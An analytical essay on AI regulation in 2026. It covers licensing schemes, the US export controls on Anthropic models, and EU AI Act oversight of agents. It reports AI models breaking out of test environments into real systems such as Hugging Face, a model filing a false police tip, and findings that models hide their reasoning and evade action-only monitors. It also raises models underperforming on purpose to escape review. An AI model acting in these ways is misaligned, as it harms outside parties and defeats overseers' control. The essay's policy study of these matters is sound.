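Some faults got through FDA review. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalls involved devices without reported clinical validation, which suggests that stronger evidence before sale could have prevented some of them. However, a recall may only require the company to correct its software, and the figures do not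 include the bad devices that the FDA kept off the market.

Since 2002, the FDA has charged device makers for reviews. The fees help pay for staff, and in return the agency commits to deadlines it negotiates with the industry. An AI regulator with the same arrangement could hire experts without waiting for Congress to increase its budget, but it would also be under pressure to decide quickly.

### China's filing system

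Since August 2023, China has checked generative AI services before their public launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply this check to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The law calls the check a filing, but it works much like a licence because a provider has to complete it before launch.

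The provider assesses its own service and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Local officials review the application before it goes to the national office. Under a technical document from February 2024, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer.

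According to the CAC, 302 services had completed the procedure by the end of 2024. Another 105 applications had used a simpler local registration for products that call a model already on file. China checks the underlying model once and asks less of companies that build on it. This makes the workload manageable, but the simpler check might miss problems that arise only in a particular use, such as a hiring tool that misreads a CV.

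The scheme shows that a state can set numerical pass marks and apply them to hundreds of services. But it was designed largely to control content. The first risk listed in the technical document is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. The document also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. A high score shows that a chatbot avoids forbidden topics, but is little evidence of whether it could help someone attack a hospital. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it privately without filing.

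Critics of licensing also see China as a warning about abuse, because a government that can keep a chatbot off the market can decide what the chatbot is allowed to tell people.

### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

The United States instead set up a voluntary assessment of "covered frontier models" through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to work out the details.

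The order defines these models by their hacking ability. Officials must develop a classified benchmark and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides which models exceed it. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or made hiring tools discriminate.

Developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. This access comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select, though press reports often describe it as a review before public release. An essay on the legal site Just Security points out that the order sets no date by which the public must get access, so a model could remain with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

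The requested delay was reportedly longer in an earlier draft of the order, at up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies in competition with China.

It is less clear whether the right experts are in charge. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* criticizes the order for giving only consulting roles to offices that have much of the government's technical knowledge of cybersecurity. This criticism applies more to the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury leads, than to the designation of models, which is the NSA's job.

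The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not limit the government's powers under other laws, so it is narrower than a promise never to require a licence. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer would need a different legal basis to challenge its designation.

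### An export licence for two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those other powers when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm describes the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, as unprecedented.

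The letter's licence requirement did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but they lost access too because Anthropic responded by disabling both models (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*).

Cyber Security News reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* that Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Journalists who saw the letter disagreed about how well he explained the decision. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald says officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. A Bloomberg report, republished as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he did not explain why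 the restrictions were necessary. The reports may differ because officials can name a possible misuse without showing that these models made it more likely.

No other agencies formally reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already warned in a letter of 18 June that the action raised important questions for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

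The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

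For those 18 days, this was a real licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it. But it does not show how well a regulator can judge a model before release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The government also published no test results that would let outsiders judge whether the models had become safer by the end of the month.

### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

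On 26 June, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model for only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner uses this sequence to argue that the system is voluntary in name only. He writes that the restrictions on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Critics of the system also include people who are not Trump's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls it a de facto licensing regime and describes it as involuntary.

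OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI acted out of fear, but does not prove it. The company might have wanted the government's help in finding security problems, or expected a cautious launch to protect its reputation. A case in which a developer refused a review and suffered for it would be better evidence.

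Others think the order strikes a reasonable balance. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, Kristian Stout praises the order for not requiring federal permission for every model, but warns that the review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies. A second Just Security essay argues instead that review should be mandatory, because a voluntary one cannot bind a developer who does not want to cooperate.

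### What the government has kept secret

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not publish it. Three kinds of information are involved:

- **The benchmark:** the order requires the process for measuring hacking ability to be classified.
- **The threshold:** officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
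- **The framework:** this should cover how companies submit models, how the government protects them and who the trusted partners are. The order did not classify it, but the White House decided not to release it.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing rough criteria, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

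The secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those at a White House meeting about it on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller laboratories did not know which models the framework covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that licensing would favour established companies, and this scheme may be doing so without a formal licence.

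By early October, two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

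### The September accord

The administration also reached a public agreement with the industry in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. It carries no fine because it is voluntary and only morally binding, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* indicates.

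The accord is less like a licence than the secret framework is, and more like voluntary certification, because it relies on companies to supervise themselves and on auditors to check them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

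On 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It is too early to tell whether the audits will find anything, or what the government will do if a company misses a deadline.

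### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A regulator that can refuse a licence can use that power to punish a company for unrelated reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this danger, although it concerns military contracts rather than the release of a model.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. The label can shut a company out of defence work.

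The government issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and courts have disagreed about them. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

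The rulings do not settle whether the Pentagon acted in good faith. A military that depends on software has a legitimate interest in whether the supplier can change or limit it. But almost any AI developer can influence its own models, so this reasoning could apply to many companies, and the government chose to apply it to one that had refused its terms.

A licensing authority with similarly broad discretion could make a developer wonder whether criticising the government would delay its next model. Conner imagines a president approving a model from a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's, or demanding secret changes to what a model may tell users. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

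Court review would help, but it can be slow. The dispute began in February, and the appeals court did not rule until September. A developer that had to delay a new model that long might accept an improper condition instead of suing.

### Expertise, delay, scope and abuse

The four schemes differ most in what happens if officials take no decision, and in how much outsiders can learn about the test.

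| Scheme | If officials do nothing | What they assess | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | The device stays off the market | Similarity to an existing device, and performance | Yes |
| China's filing | The service cannot launch to the public | Training data and answers, especially political content | Mostly, including pass marks |
| Voluntary US review | The developer may release the model | Hacking ability | No |
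| US export licence | Foreign nationals get no access | National security risk | The law is public, but no test for models |

**Expertise** seems easiest to build for familiar products. The FDA can compare a new image-reading program with older ones and measure its errors against known diagnoses. A regulator of hiring tools could similarly test each tool on the same set of CVs. But nobody has a comparable set of past catastrophes for testing frontier models.

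The more a reviewer tries to learn, the longer the review delays release. The FDA's 90-day target is feasible partly because most devices need no clinical trial. Thirty days may be enough to measure a model's hacking ability, but at the pace of updates Ball describes, the developer would produce about four more versions in that time.

The **scope** of a scheme depends on the interests of the authority that runs it. China's regulator looks mainly at content, and the NSA looks mainly at hacking. Neither would protect the bakery worker whose CV the hiring tool misread. A single agency that covered all these harms would need several kinds of specialist.

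Rejecting a licensing law does not remove the risk of abuse, because the US government restricted Anthropic's models without one. But a licensing law would not necessarily prevent abuse either, since the Pentagon was using powers that Congress had granted.

None of these schemes can show whether an authority would recognise a catastrophic danger in time. Nobody may ever learn that a model the authority refused was safe, and the harm from a dangerous model it approved might take years to appear. A regulator could measure its testers' skill by giving them older models with abilities that users discovered only after release, and counting how many of those abilities the testers find in 30 days without being told what they are.

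## Does oversight in use fit general-purpose models and AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, such as searching websites, running programs and sending emails. Most new agents run on a general-purpose model. Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its ranking program with a hiring agent, and a manager asks it to find two cashiers for a shop. The agent writes and publishes an advert, reads the applications, invites six people to an interview and rejects everyone else. It may email the rejections before a recruiter opens the file.

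### What Article 14 takes for granted

Article 14 would apply to this agent because screening job applicants is a high-risk use. But its wording suits a program that produces a score and then waits. It assumes the system has an intended purpose, the overseer can interpret its output, and there is time to step in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and always halt or reverse its actions.

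The difficulty with purpose arises before anyone switches the agent on. A company may sell an agent for "office tasks", which are not on the list of high-risk uses. If a supermarket chain then decides to screen applicants with it, Article 25 treats the chain as the provider, which makes it responsible for designing oversight into software it did not write. Or a manager might ask the agent to clear the recruitment inbox, and the agent might do so by ranking the applicants and rejecting the weakest. The chain would then have no overseer in place, because nobody had chosen a high-risk use.

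The agent's output is also harder to interpret. A ranking program gives the recruiter one score per applicant, but the agent may take 40 actions to fill a vacancy. If it gets each action right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes all 40 without a mistake only 67% of the time. An early mistake can also make later actions look sensible. If the agent advertises a part-time job as full-time, rejecting everyone who wants to work part-time will be consistent with the advertisement.

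Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, which an overseer can check. This reasoning is becoming less dependable as a check, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. These results weaken any oversight plan that relies on reading an agent's own account of its work, though they do not show that an ordinary hiring agent would mislead a recruiter.

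Stopping an agent "in a safe state" can be difficult too. If the recruiter presses the stop button after half the rejections have gone out, those rejections can't be recalled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for documentation of how autonomous the agent is and what happens if it does not perform an action, including the effect on the business.

Language models learn from text that contains many examples of people, organisations and AI systems evading oversight, and the paper also warns that an agent might imitate them. Designers of lifts never faced this risk, but the paper argues that any standard for Article 14 has to address it.

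### Tests that reached real systems

In several incidents in 2026, agents acted outside the limits people intended. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

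In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

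Anthropic's staff knew far more about the model than a recruiter knows about a hiring agent, and it still took them two months to deal with the false tip. A stop button would not have helped during that time because nobody knew to press it. However, these incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because some of the tests asked models to hack and a count of incidents means little without the number of tests that went as planned. The configuration mistake was also a human one, and a better check of the test environment might have caught it.

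Article 14 would not have covered these tests, because they did not involve a high-risk system that a deployer was using. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider which tools the model can access. This matters for agents, because a model that can run programs and send emails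 can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
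- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

These providers must address risks that include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act therefore makes the developer responsible for keeping control of a powerful model, whereas Article 14 prepares a person at the deployer to control one system.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. Those that do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate method of complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

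The Code also deals with who is responsible for systemic risk inside the company. Its Commitment 8 is the subject of a report that the Commission published in October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Developers must allocate four responsibilities, which for a model with strong hacking abilities might work as follows:

| Responsibility | Possible arrangement |
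|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A board committee questions the plan to release the model |
| Risk ownership | The executive in charge of the model has to keep its hacking risk acceptable |
| Support and monitoring | A risk team outside product development tracks test results and incidents |
| Assurance | Internal auditors or an outside firm check whether the other three are doing their jobs |

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. This resembles the deployer's duty to support its overseers, but it applies to the managers who can delay a launch. It also shares some of the logic of Laux's divided institutions, but here everyone except an outside auditor works for the company that wants to sell the model.

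### The AI Office's powers over models

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers cover the companies behind the models that agents run on (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

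The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* (European Commission edition). It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

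Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers suitable commitments during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

If there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

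The Office may lack the staff to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier that year, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

The Office also needs to hear about problems in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He called on the Office to use its powers more actively. An authority that learns about an incident this way depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

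### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Act distinguishes a model from an agent built on it. The AI Office already supervised the models, and the Digital Omnibus gave it a larger role in supervising the systems that developers build on them, including agents.

The original Article 75 let the Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The Commission's 2025 proposal aimed to centralise oversight of "a large number of AI systems", in the words of a document on the Council of the EU's website. The final law centralises this oversight with several exceptions, so summaries of the proposal are not a reliable guide to the law. The table compares the original Act with the adopted text, which the Council also publishes.

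| | Original Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| System and model from the same provider | AI Office has power to supervise | AI Office alone is responsible, with exceptions |
| System and model from two companies in one group | Article 75 gives the Office no such power | AI Office alone is responsible, with the same exceptions |
| System in a very large online platform or search engine | Article 75 gives the Office no such power | AI Office alone is responsible |
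| Other systems built on another company's model | National authorities | National authorities |
| Serious incidents with high-risk systems under the Office | Provider reports to a national authority | Provider reports to the AI Office |

The exceptions for systems built on a company's own model cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also cover certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

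If a model developer sells its own hiring agent to a supermarket chain, the AI Office will check whether the agent's design meets Article 14. A national authority will check whether the chain has appointed competent overseers, because the Office is not responsible for deployers unrelated to the developer. If a small software company builds the same agent on the developer's model, national authorities will supervise both the software company and the chain, and the Office will supervise only the model.

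The split could slow an investigation. A national inspector who finds that recruiters cannot stop the agent may suspect a design fault, but has to ask the AI Office to deal with it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it does act, it can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the agent and question staff. The detailed procedure for these cases was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on it.

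### How close this comes to a licence

Under the Act's central supervision, a developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, as it would under a licensing system. The Commission can block a model in an emergency, but only if it notices the danger in time and finds initial evidence of a breach.

The Act and licensing also differ in when they apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Developers of models with systemic risk must consider risks from development, but it is still doubtful how far the Office could have intervened over the unreleased model in the OpenAI incident. Some supporters of licensing want to require a licence for training or internal use, which would cover the period before release.

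One check in the Omnibus works more like a licence. A high-risk system under the AI Office that needs an outside conformity assessment cannot go on sale until it passes, and the Office is responsible for the assessment. This should mainly affect some biometric systems, because AI in regulated products is usually outside the Office's responsibility and most other providers assess themselves. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office may entrust the assessment to notified bodies. Under the adopted text, the Commission must do so, which leaves the testing to specialists while the central authority remains in charge.

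The new law also requires notified bodies to specify which types of AI they are competent to assess, and the official list of types now includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. But a provider of a hiring agent would still assess its own product unless the Commission extended outside assessment to employment.

### The argument for moving oversight to the developer

One reading of this evidence is that oversight should not rely on the person using an agent. A recruiter sees only one company's copy of the agent, whereas the developer can study the model across many tasks, retrain it and correct a fault for every customer. If models act too quickly for people to follow and reveal less of their reasoning, people have to make the important decisions before release. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers leaned partly towards this view in November when they asked for independent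 European evaluation of AI, although they also wanted stronger human oversight.

The 2026 incidents support this reading because the danger came from how the models pursued their tasks, which no recruiter could have changed. But they also expose a weakness in it, because most of them happened during tests, and this reading relies on testing before release as the safeguard. Developers have to contain and supervise their tests, so moving oversight to them does not remove the need for people who notice when an agent goes wrong.

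A developer's tests are also unlikely to reveal faults that depend on one employer's documents and instructions, such as the misread CV, so someone at the employer still has to find them.

### The argument for slowing agents down

The other reading starts from Article 14's requirement that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. If an agent works too fast for that, the provider has to slow it down or restrict what it can do. On this reading, Article 14 limits how much autonomy a company may sell for a high-risk purpose, and its assumptions about purpose, output and time are conditions the agent has to meet.

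*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives this reading some support. It says that having a person approve or reject a proposed action, and recording the decision, is the kind of oversight the Act envisions. But it warns that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

A rough calculation shows why. If the hiring agent takes 40 actions for each of 100 vacancies, a recruiter who spends 30 seconds approving each action needs about 33 hours. Suppose only three actions per vacancy matter much to applicants: publishing the advert, inviting people to interviews and sending rejections. The recruiter could spend four minutes on each of those and finish in 20 hours.

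The chain could therefore give the agent different permissions for different actions:

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reading applications and drafting letters | No approval, but a recruiter checks a sample every week |
| Publishing adverts and inviting applicants | A recruiter approves each one |
| Sending rejections | The agent prepares a batch, and a recruiter reviews it before it goes out |
| Opening payroll or medical records | No access |

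This is similar to the limits set in advance that Baum and Laux count as a form of oversight. It also restores some of the conditions that Article 14 assumes. The agent has a defined job, the recruiter has a specific proposal to judge, and nothing irreversible happens until the recruiter has had time to judge it.

Choosing the right limits is difficult because actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent might read about an applicant's disability to arrange an accessible interview, then later use that information to rank the applicants. A rule applied to each action separately would miss this. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* instead applies policies to an agent's path, the sequence of actions it has taken. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly argues that Article 14 requires deciding case by case how much human involvement an agent needs, but finds that no existing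 infrastructure for controlling agents in operation does this.

Limits on an agent's access also have to work in practice. Anthropic intended its tests to stay in a simulation, but one configuration mistake gave the models access to real systems. An employer with no security specialists could make a similar mistake when it connects an agent to its email and personnel files. The employer could reduce the damage by having separate software enforce the permissions, so that the agent never holds the password to the payroll system.

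Limiting agents also has a commercial cost, because companies buy them to save staff time and a rival with looser limits will look cheaper. Article 14 could reduce the pressure to loosen limits by binding every provider of high-risk agents in the EU, but it will not apply to hiring agents until December 2027, and a general office agent will remain outside it unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose. The developer's duties already apply to the most capable models behind both kinds of agent. For the hiring agent, the two readings are compatible, because the developer can test whether the model tends to exceed its permissions and the employer can decide which permissions to give it.
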